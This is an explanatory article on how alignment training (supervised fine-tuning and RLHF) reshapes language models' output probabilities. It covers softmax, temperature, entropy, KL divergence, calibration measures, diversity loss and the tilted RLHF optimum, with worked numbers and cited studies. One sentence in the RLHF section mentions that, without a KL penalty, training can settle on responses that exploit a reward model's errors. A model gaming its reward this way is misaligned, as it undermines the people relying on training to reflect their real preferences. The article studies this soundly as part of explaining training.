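# How Alignment Training Changes the Output Probabilities of Language Models

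## What is a language model's output distribution, and what is alignment training?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. These probabilities are its output distribution. Developers first train the model to predict ordinary text, then use alignment training to make it follow instructions and answer in ways people prefer. An aligned model still assigns probabilities to what could come next, but the probabilities are different. The change matters to anyone who draws several answers from a model and wants them to differ, or who uses an answer's probability to judge how likely it is to be right.

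### From logits to whole responses

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words are single tokens, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of twelve words. They also give an illustrative model with a vocabulary of only four words. After the context "so long and thanks for", it gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. These probabilities together are the model's output distribution for that context. To generate text, a program draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again on the longer text.

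The network's raw output is a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose a question has three possible one-token answers, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, the total is 11.11, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is always 2.72 times as probable.

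Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. At temperature 0.5, the logits above become 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2, the probabilities are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order of the answers never changes. People adjust temperature to reduce two problems that Jurafsky and Martin describe. Always taking the top token gives generic, repetitive text, while sampling at temperature 1 picks odd tokens too often, because the many rare tokens together have a sizeable share of the probability.

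The probability of a whole response follows from the chain rule. Each token's probability is conditional on the prompt and on every token before it, and the response's probability is their product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

In the textbook example, "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", so "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The product shrinks quickly as a response gets longer, and a response of 100 tokens has a probability of roughly 0.00003 even if each token has probability 0.9. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the usual correction for comparing responses of different lengths, which is to take the T-th root of the product for a response of T tokens (0.9 in this example). Small changes in token probabilities also compound. If training raises the probability of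 each of those 100 tokens from 0.90 to 0.95, the whole response becomes more than 200 times as probable.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The formula is H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the outcomes, and the natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. The distribution over the three answers above has an entropy of 0.83 nats at temperature 1 and 0.44 nats at temperature 0.5. An even split would give 1.10 nats, and certainty about one answer would give 0.

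The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q)

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the log probability of an outcome under P minus its log probability under Q, averaged over outcomes drawn from P. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. For example, if P is the distribution over the three answers at temperature 1 and Q is the distribution over the same answers at temperature 0.5, then KL(P‖Q) is 0.16 nats and KL(Q‖P) is 0.12 nats.

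The direction of the KL divergence matters greatly when Q is extreme. If Q puts all its probability on the first answer, KL(Q‖P) rises only to 0.41, because the two dropped answers never appear in samples from Q. KL(P‖Q) becomes infinite, because those answers make up a third of samples from P but have zero probability under Q. A training method that uses KL(P‖Q) therefore penalizes dropping acceptable answers much more heavily than one that uses KL(Q‖P). Pretraining in effect minimizes KL(data‖model). The penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the opposite direction, KL(new model‖earlier model), with the earlier model held fixed.

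### Why pretraining favours the frequencies in the data

At each position in the training text, the pretraining loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the token that followed. Suppose that after some context the text continues with one token 60% of the time and with another 40%. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67 nats. Assigning 0.9 and 0.1 gives a loss of 0.98, and an even split gives 0.69. The true frequencies give the lowest average loss because that loss equals the entropy of the data plus KL(data‖model). Only the KL term depends on the model, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the model's probabilities match the data.

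Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains that log loss and the Brier score, a squared error defined below, are both strictly proper. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that for log loss, it makes no difference whether one scores tokens or whole sequences, because the log of a product is a sum of logs.

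Many natural-looking scores do not give honest reporting the highest average score. One example is a score equal to the probability assigned to the token that occurred. In the 60/40 case, honest reporting scores 0.52 on average, while putting all the probability on the more common token scores 0.60. A plain reward for good answers works the same way, and it pushes a model towards certainty.

The argument so far concerns the best possible predictor, which no real network is. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give a simple example in which minimizing log loss yields inaccurate probabilities. One class is spread evenly along a line from −3 to 1 and another from −1 to 3. A logistic regression fitted to these classes by log loss gives probabilities that are badly off, even though a constant forecast of 0.5 would match the frequencies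 perfectly. They prove that a predictor's probabilities nearly match the frequencies if no simple adjustment of its outputs would reduce its loss by much.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply a version of this to language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider the set of all strings to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Suppose the model gives this set a total probability of 70%, but the set makes up 60% of the real text. If every probability in the set is multiplied by a factor *s* and all probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1, the slope of the loss at *s* = 1 equals the gap, 0.10. Reducing *s* slightly would therefore lower the loss. Any network flexible enough to learn this rescaling should already have learned it. The result covers only one threshold, so it is weaker than matching frequencies at every level.

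Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the reasoning from strings to answers grouped by meaning. Their version also requires that the model can predict, before writing its first token, how likely it is to end up at each answer. They prove some parts of the argument, and the others are conjectures supported by experiments.

However, a claim can be common in the training text and still be false. If half the pages on a subject repeat a misconception, a model minimizes log loss by giving the misconception half the probability. Rare facts lead to errors even when the training text is accurate. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, and that a base model without such errors would have to be miscalibrated.

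### The usual order of training

Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages of training. The first, pretraining, trains a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model holds most of the knowledge but tends to continue a request instead of carrying it out. For example, when an early GPT model was instructed to translate "The small dog" into French, it wrote that the small dog crossed the road.

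Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on instructions paired with good responses but computes the loss only on the responses. Preference training then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one response as better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model using a reward model, a second network that predicts which response people would prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems in areas such as mathematics and a program or answer key checks the results.

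Two openly documented model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, follow this order with DPO as the preference stage, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Other recipes use a different order. For example, the recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) has eight stages: SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction-following, then three rounds of training with tools, and finally RLHF.

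Pretraining has also become less distinct from the later stages of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model whose pretraining includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, followed by several "mid-training" stages before SFT that introduce examples of agent work. Such a base model has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, so comparing it with its aligned version isolates the effect of alignment training less cleanly than the same comparison did a few years ago.

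### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Calibration describes a set of answers as a whole, so it does not identify which ones are wrong.

The standard picture is the reliability diagram. One sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots the share that are right in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

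ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

In an example with 100 answers, 50 have a confidence of 0.95, and 40 of those are right. Another 30 have a confidence of 0.70, and 18 of those are right. The last 20 have a confidence of 0.55, and 11 of those are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15, 0.10 and 0. ECE weights each gap by its group's share of the answers, so it is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.105.

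Two other measures usually appear beside it. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0; lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Here are the same 100 answers under three sets of reported confidences:

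| Confidence reported for the three groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95, 0.70, 0.55 | 0.105 | 0.216 | 0.64 |
| 0.80, 0.60, 0.55 | 0 | 0.202 | 0.64 |
| 0.69 for every answer | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |

The second row corrects the calibration of the first but has the same AUROC, because the answers are still ranked in the same order by confidence. The third row shows a weakness of ECE that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. Always reporting the overall accuracy as the confidence gives an ECE of zero but no information about which answers are correct. They also note that ECE depends on the choice of bins.

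A model can rank its answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, a model that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.91 to every wrong one, and is right half the time, has an AUROC of 1. A user who knew to discard every answer below 0.95 would remove all the errors. But the model's average confidence is 0.95 and its accuracy is 0.50, so its ECE is 0.45. A user who read 0.91 as a 91% chance of being right would be relying on answers that are always wrong.

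Calibration can also worsen as accuracy improves. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported this trend in neural network classifiers, but in 2023 Błasiok and colleagues described newer image classifiers and language models as surprisingly well calibrated. Developers of leading models now seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

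### Three confidence signals

All these measures need a confidence score for each answer, and there are three common places to get one.

Token probability is the probability that the output distribution assigns to the answer's tokens, often corrected for length. It needs no extra prompting or sampling. It is less reliable for free-form answers because the probability of one answer is split among different wordings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

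Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids this problem. Nakkiran and colleagues sample many responses at temperature 1, use another model to reduce each to a short answer, and take the share of the most common answer as the confidence. If 67 of 100 responses mean Paris, the confidence is 0.67, which estimates the total probability of all strings that mean Paris. A related measure, semantic entropy, also groups the samples by meaning but computes the entropy across the groups, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains. Agreement depends on the sampling temperature. For the three-answer model from earlier, the confidence would be 67% at temperature 1 and 87% at 0.5, even though the model's knowledge is the same. A model can also give the same wrong answer consistently, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) acknowledges.

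Stated confidence is the answer a model writes, such as "80%", when a prompt asks how sure it is. The model samples that answer from its output distribution, as it does all its text, and the number need not match either of the other two signals. Stated confidence is the only one of the three that an ordinary reader can see in a single response.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows how much an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. The experiment used five open instruction-tuned models and four question-answering datasets. It kept each model's answers and stated confidences fixed and changed only the text placed before an answer when measuring its token probability. The answers' length-corrected probability averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which included instructions to give a best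 guess and the probability that it was correct. Token probability also became better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers, with its AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757, above the 0.702 for stated confidence. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. Judged by token probability, the models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt.

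## What does supervised fine-tuning on example responses do to the probabilities?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the pretraining loss to a much narrower set of texts. Each training example is a prompt x and a response y that a person or another model wrote for it. The training program joins the two in a chat format, with special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and computes

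L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of the response only, and the prompt serves as context.

Supervised fine-tuning still uses log loss, so the argument about proper scoring rules carries over from pretraining. A model gets the lowest average loss by matching the probability that the demonstrators, whoever wrote the example responses, would give each response. This causes some intended narrowing, because a base model puts much of its probability on continuing the user's request or wandering off topic, which demonstrators don't do. Beyond that, the loss doesn't favor any one kind of acceptable answer. If half the demonstrators would answer a request for a poem with a sonnet and half with free verse, the ideal model would write each half the time. Real fine-tuned models usually produce a narrower range of responses than this, because of the data and the number of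 times they train on it.

### One response per prompt

Suppose demonstrators open 60% of their responses with "Sure" and 40% with "The", whatever the prompt, and the dataset holds one response per prompt. A model that learns only these frequencies assigns the two openings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on every prompt, and its average loss on the first token is 0.67 nats. A model that memorizes which opening went with each prompt has a first-token loss near zero on the same data.

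On a new prompt, the second model has no memorized response to reproduce, but its predictions may still be as sharp as they were in training. Suppose it gives 0.95 to "Sure" on 60% of new prompts and 0.95 to "The" on the rest, depending on accidental resemblances to training prompts. Across many prompts, it opens with "Sure" 59% of the time, which is about right. But the entropy for any single prompt has dropped from 0.67 to 0.20 nats, so ten responses to the same prompt will nearly all open the same way. The model's loss on new prompts is 1.46 nats, more than twice that of the model that learned the habit.

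In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) show that one training step raises the logit of the token that appears in the training data in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. In their example, four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the data contain the third. The logits change by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1, times the learning rate.

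The objection that supervised fine-tuning has no stopping point short of certainty holds when a context always has the same continuation. When the model treats all prompts alike, the effects of opposing examples balance out. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.6 and "The" has a probability of 0.4. Six "Sure" examples each raise the logit of "Sure" by 0.4, and four "The" examples each lower it by 0.6, so the net change is zero. The effects no longer cancel once the model can tell the prompts apart.

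Including several different responses to each prompt in the training data restores some diversity without changing the loss function. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a model writes several solutions to each problem in sequence, each time given its earlier attempts and asked for a different one. It then trains on every solution as if it had written each independently. This raised output diversity and the chance that at least one of many attempts is right. But if the dataset's size is fixed, more solutions per problem means fewer problems. With 300 examples in total, *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) found the largest gains at three solutions per problem.

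### Repeated epochs

An epoch is one pass through the dataset. Memorizing earlier examples does little to lower the loss in the first epoch, when every example is new, but it does lower the loss from the second epoch on, when examples repeat. Most recipes use more than one epoch. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) lists two for Olmo 3, two to three for DeepSeek-R1 and 15 for LIMO, a small reasoning dataset. *SRFT* (2025) measured entropy during SFT of base models and reported a brief rise, then a sustained fall.

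Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, measured how much this harms performance. They trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on 12,000 competition mathematics problems, using only the answer as the response, and tested it on 500 others. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N samples is correct.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4K |
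| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After epoch 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| After epoch 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

The model became more likely to answer correctly with one sample but less likely to produce at least one correct answer across many samples. Its confidence in its top answer kept growing over the four epochs, and few of its highly confident answers were right. Chen and colleagues explain the trade-off with two hypothetical models and two problems. The first model gives a probability of 1 to the right answer on one problem and to a wrong answer on the other, so it scores 50% however many samples are drawn. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 on both problems, so it scores 10% with one sample and over 99% with fifty.

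Kopiczko and colleagues found the opposite effect on accuracy. They trained the base version of Olmo 3 7B on long worked reasoning for a fixed 51,200 steps. After one epoch on 51,200 examples, the model averaged 17% accuracy on three hard benchmarks and solved 40% of problems at least once in 4 or 16 attempts. After 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, these figures were 39% and 74%. The model trained on repeated examples showed the usual signs of severe overfitting: it predicted every training token correctly, its loss on held-out examples rose, and its entropy fell.

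Repetition sharpened the distribution in both experiments but hurt results in only one. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. Only 24% of the single-epoch model's responses finished within the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished response cannot be right. Long reasoning also allows more variety, because samples of several thousand tokens can diverge even when most tokens are nearly certain. Too much repetition still hurt a smaller model, Qwen3 4B, which did best at 8 to 16 epochs and whose accuracy had fallen from 29% to 12% by 128 epochs.

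### Demonstrations from other models, and house style

When an aligned model writes the example responses, the target distribution is already narrow before training starts. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compares human responses to about 15,000 questions with a dozen models' responses to the same questions. It reports perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so 1 means perfect prediction and 7 is equivalent to an even choice among seven tokens. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had a median perplexity of 1.3 on its own responses, 2.6 on those of other small models and 7.0 on human ones. The human figure is high partly because Llama's predictions don't match how people write, and not only because human writing is varied. The models' responses were also sampled at temperature 0.7, which made them less varied than samples from the models'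 unadjusted probabilities would be.

They then fine-tuned the 8B model on each kind of data for three epochs and measured how predictable the new responses were to the original model. Perplexity was 1.30 for the original model's own responses, 1.26 after training on only its own text, 1.38 after training on text from four models, and 2.68 after training on human text. The order was the same for a 70B model. Both models had already gone through alignment training, so the increase after training on human text suggests that SFT can widen a distribution as well as narrow it.

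Unlike memorization, a uniform house style narrows the optimum itself. If a style guide told every demonstrator to open with "Sure", the 60/40 split would become 100/0, and even a model with no tendency to memorize would learn those probabilities. Model-written datasets tend to have a house style even when nobody specified one. For example, an OpenAI model produced the Alpaca dataset's 52,000 instructions and responses by expanding 175 human-written seed tasks. Much of the similarity among model-written responses is in their wording. Schaffelder and Gatt scored the lexical diversity of human responses at 89 out of 100 and that of model-written ones at 80, while scores on a measure based on meaning barely differed.

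### How much does SFT sharpen the distribution on its own?

Most released chat models have been through several stages of training, which makes the effect of SFT hard to isolate. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, therefore included three models with only pretraining, which they fine-tuned on Alpaca. They measured Self-BLEU, the overlap in words and phrases among responses to one prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100. Self-BLEU more than tripled on short instructions in all three models, for instance from 12.7 to 44.5 for a 12B Mistral model, and roughly doubled on short stories. Quality ratings from a model judge also rose, so some of the lost variety was bad text.

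Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. SFT on 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's diversity. A second version, trained on responses from more varied sources, had lost 38% after SFT. Earlier work by Guo and colleagues had found that SFT had minimal effect, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the breadth of the data explains why the two studies' results differ.

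The comparison between 62% and 38% is confounded because the second version started from the first one's SFT checkpoint and trained further. That additional round of SFT recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that the first had removed. Together with Schaffelder and Gatt's results, this suggests that a single figure can't describe the effect of SFT. The studies also disagree about which kind of variety SFT reduces. Klypa and Cherednichenko found much more repetition of words and phrases, whereas in Olmo 3 the variety of wording held steady or increased while the meanings became more similar. The Olmo figures come from sampling at temperature 0.6 and could differ at 1.

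### Calibration after fine-tuning

The memorizing model above is also badly calibrated, because it gives its preferred opening a probability of 95% but agrees with a demonstrator on new prompts only 52% of the time. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in LLaMA 7B, an early open model. They fine-tuned it for three epochs on either Alpaca or OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, using the same amount of data from each. They measured ECE on predicting ordinary text, naming entities in Wikipedia sentences and answering multiple-choice questions.

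Fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, though accuracy stayed roughly stable. Training on Alpaca worsened calibration the most, and calibration error grew with more epochs in almost every setting. On multiple-choice questions, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one epoch, but its calibration worsened quickly after that. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, calibration worsened only slightly. Subsequent RLHF, also with LoRA, did not raise the error significantly.

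Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to diversity, and showed that Alpaca's responses are more similar to one another in meaning. They call this explanation mostly intuition. The datasets also differ in who wrote them, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of authorship.

Newer evidence is more mixed. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models on translation, question answering and mathematics and checked twelve confidence measures. Of the 216 combinations, confidence became a worse guide to quality in 112 and a better one in 104. This does not refute the 2023 result, because the 2026 study's score, like AUROC, depends only on how well confidence ranks the outputs. The study also found that SFT tended to make measures based on token probability overconfident.

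### Losses that preserve entropy

Li and colleagues propose changing the loss instead of the data. Their method, GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization), changes how much each training step moves each token's logit. Standard SFT weights these changes by the model's own probabilities, while GEM uses a sharpened copy of them, made by dividing the logits by a number β (0.7 in their experiments). For the four-token example, the sharpened probabilities are 0.46, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.06, so the logits move by −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06. Compared with standard SFT, this lowers the strongest competitor's logit more and lowers the logit of the least likely token, which may be a sensible alternative from pretraining, less. The updates also shrink sooner. Once the observed token has a probability of 0.9 against a single rival, its logit rises by 0.04 per step instead of 0.10.

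The "game" is between the model and the sharpened copy, and it settles when the copy matches the data. The model ends up flatter than the data, at softmax(β ln p), where p is the demonstrators' distribution. In the 60/40 case that is 57/43. Klypa and Cherednichenko later proved that GEM is equivalent to ordinary log loss on probabilities computed at temperature β. At the exact optimum, training normally and sampling at temperature 1/β, or about 1.43, would give the same distribution. They argue that real training stops well short of the optimum, so the two methods differ in practice. The equivalence also implies that where a prompt has only one response, GEM's optimum still gives that response probability 1, so training still pushes the model toward memorizing it, only more slowly.

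Li and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B for three epochs on UltraFeedback, a set of model-written responses. The entropy of its output was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with the standard loss. In a set of programming problems, at least one of 100 attempts succeeded on 82.5% of the problems with GEM and 75.5% with the standard loss, while performance on direct generation was almost identical. GEM also reduced the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities during fine-tuning, from an average of 1.5 points to 0.3 over six benchmarks.

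Klypa and Cherednichenko confirmed the gain in variety on other models. They also tested their own loss, TOFU, which adds extra weight on tokens that the model underpredicts. These are the Self-BLEU scores on short instructions for the three models with pretraining only, where lower means more varied:

| Model | Before SFT | Standard SFT | GEM | TOFU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 12B | 12.7 | 44.5 | 27.7 | 21.2 |
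| OLMo 2 13B | 13.9 | 45.0 | 27.0 | 21.3 |
| Pythia 12B | 8.4 | 35.9 | 17.6 | 16.1 |

Both losses lowered quality by 0.1 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and neither restored the base model's variety. More variety did not always lead to more correct answers. On grade-school mathematics, all three models trained with GEM scored 4 to 6 points lower on problems solved over repeated attempts than the same models trained with the standard loss.

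Several newer methods aim to keep entropy high during SFT because the reinforcement learning that follows depends on the model trying different outputs. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that adding an entropy bonus only during reinforcement learning often helps little, because SFT has already lowered the model's entropy. Its method raises entropy during SFT, but only at tokens where the model was already uncertain. *SED-SFT* (2026) also avoids raising entropy at tokens that leave little room for choice, and reports better mathematics results after reinforcement learning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a constrained form of SFT kept entropy higher throughout reinforcement learning and produced a better final model than standard SFT did.

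## What distribution does RLHF aim for, and why is it narrower than the base model's?

Supervised fine-tuning moves a model toward the frequencies in its example responses, whereas RLHF moves it toward a distribution that appears in no dataset. A short formula defines that distribution exactly in terms of a reward model, a reference model and the strength of a penalty. Researchers agree on the formula but disagree about how narrow the result is in practice and whether training ever reaches the distribution the formula defines.

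### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF starts from raters' choices between two responses to the same prompt. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with one response recommending coffee and the other tea. The reward model gives each response a score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first response:

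P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

This is a softmax with the rewards as logits, so the probabilities depend only on the gap between the rewards. With a gap of 0, raters choose each response half the time, and with a gap of 1, they choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time.

Developers fit the rewards by minimizing log loss on the raters' choices. Log loss is strictly proper, so a perfect fit reproduces the raters' frequencies. If 70% of them choose coffee over tea, coffee's reward is 0.85 higher, and if 51% do, it is 0.04 higher. The size of the gap reflects how many raters were in the minority. It doesn't show why they disagreed, because the gap is the same whether 70% of raters always choose coffee or every rater chooses it 70% of the time.

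### The objective and its optimum

A model that maximized average reward and nothing else would give the top-scoring response every time. Even with a 51–49 split, it would always recommend coffee. The top score may also be a mistake. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that without a penalty, training can settle on a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's errors. RLHF therefore maximizes

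J = average reward − β × KL(new model‖reference model)

The reference model is usually the SFT model. β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from it.

Finding the best distribution takes three steps. For a single prompt, let p(y) be the new model's probability of response y and p_ref(y) the reference model's. Then

J = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / p_ref(y)]

First, r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), so both sums fit under one logarithm:

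J = −β Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / (p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

Second, the quantity p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) generally doesn't sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its total, Z, makes it a distribution:

p*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Third, putting Z p*(y) back into the logarithm gives

J = β ln Z − β KL(p‖p*)

Z doesn't depend on the new model, and the KL term is zero only when p equals p*, so the optimum is p*. In this tilted distribution, each output's probability is its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

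Take the three-answer model from earlier, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and give the answers rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. At β = 0.5, the multipliers are e², e and 1, or 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The products are 4.92, 0.67 and 0.09. Dividing by their total of 5.67 gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At β = 0.05, the multipliers are e²⁰, e¹⁰ and 1, and the first answer takes over 99.99% of the probability. Scoring three candidate distributions shows why:

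| Distribution | Average reward | KL from reference | J at β = 0.5 | J at β = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference: 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| First answer only | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Dropping two of the three answers produces a KL divergence of only 0.41 nats from the base model. The resulting penalty outweighs the extra reward at β = 0.5 but not at β = 0.05.

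The formula doesn't always narrow the distribution. Reversing the rewards to 0, 0.5 and 1 gives each answer a probability of exactly one third at β = 0.5, which raises entropy from 0.83 to 1.10 nats. When the penalty is strong enough that the distribution shifts only slightly, entropy falls if responses with higher reference probability also tend to earn higher rewards, and rises if they tend to earn lower ones. With a weak enough penalty, the highest-reward response gets nearly all the probability in either case. At β = 0.05, the reversed rewards raise the third answer's probability from 9% to 99.99%.

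*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula in a different way, by showing that among all distributions with a given average reward, the tilted distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. Perfect training would therefore move the model no further from the reference than its gain in reward requires. But the objective doesn't require the model to cover the full range of acceptable responses.

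### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Under a ban on curse words, for example, responses that contain one get a multiplier of 0 and all others get 1, so the model never produces a curse word and the other responses keep their probabilities relative to each other.

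On this reading, the KL penalty prevents collapse. Without it, the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring sequences, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training explores every possible response. Korbak and colleagues point to experiments in translation, summarization, dialogue and code, among other tasks, where maximizing reward made text less fluent and less varied. They argue that with the penalty, the model keeps the fluency and diversity of the original. They add that methods that minimize a divergence from a target distribution without reinforcement learning also work well, so they attribute RLHF's success to minimizing the divergence.

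But a Bayesian posterior can be very narrow if the evidence is strong, and β sets the strength of the evidence. Cutting β from 0.5 to 0.05 raises every multiplier exp(r/β) to the tenth power, as if the same evidence had been observed ten times. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls this multiplier a pseudo-likelihood. It isn't the probability of any observed data, so Bayes' rule alone doesn't determine the right β. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives limited guidance on settings like β.

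GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out what the usual settings imply. Z cancels when one compares two responses, which leaves

ln [p*(y₁) / p*(y₂)] = ln [p_ref(y₁) / p_ref(y₂)] + (r₁ − r₂) / β

At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 means that raters choose the better response only 52.5% of the time, so a barely noticeable preference among raters becomes a near-certainty in the distribution RLHF aims for.

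The effect of a reward gap depends heavily on β and on the scale of the rewards, since only r/β enters the formula. Xiao and colleagues trained with β between 0.1 and 1. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio between two responses' probabilities by only 2.7, while a gap of 1 multiplies it by about 22,000.

The optimum can also be narrow when rewards are equal. If two responses earn the same reward, the last term is zero and their ratio stays what it was in the reference model, whatever β is. Suppose the first two of the three answers are right and earn 1, and the third earns 0. As β shrinks, their probabilities under the optimum approach 0.73, 0.27 and 0. If the reference model makes one response a thousand times as likely as another, equally rewarded one, the optimum does too, so any narrowing from SFT carries over.

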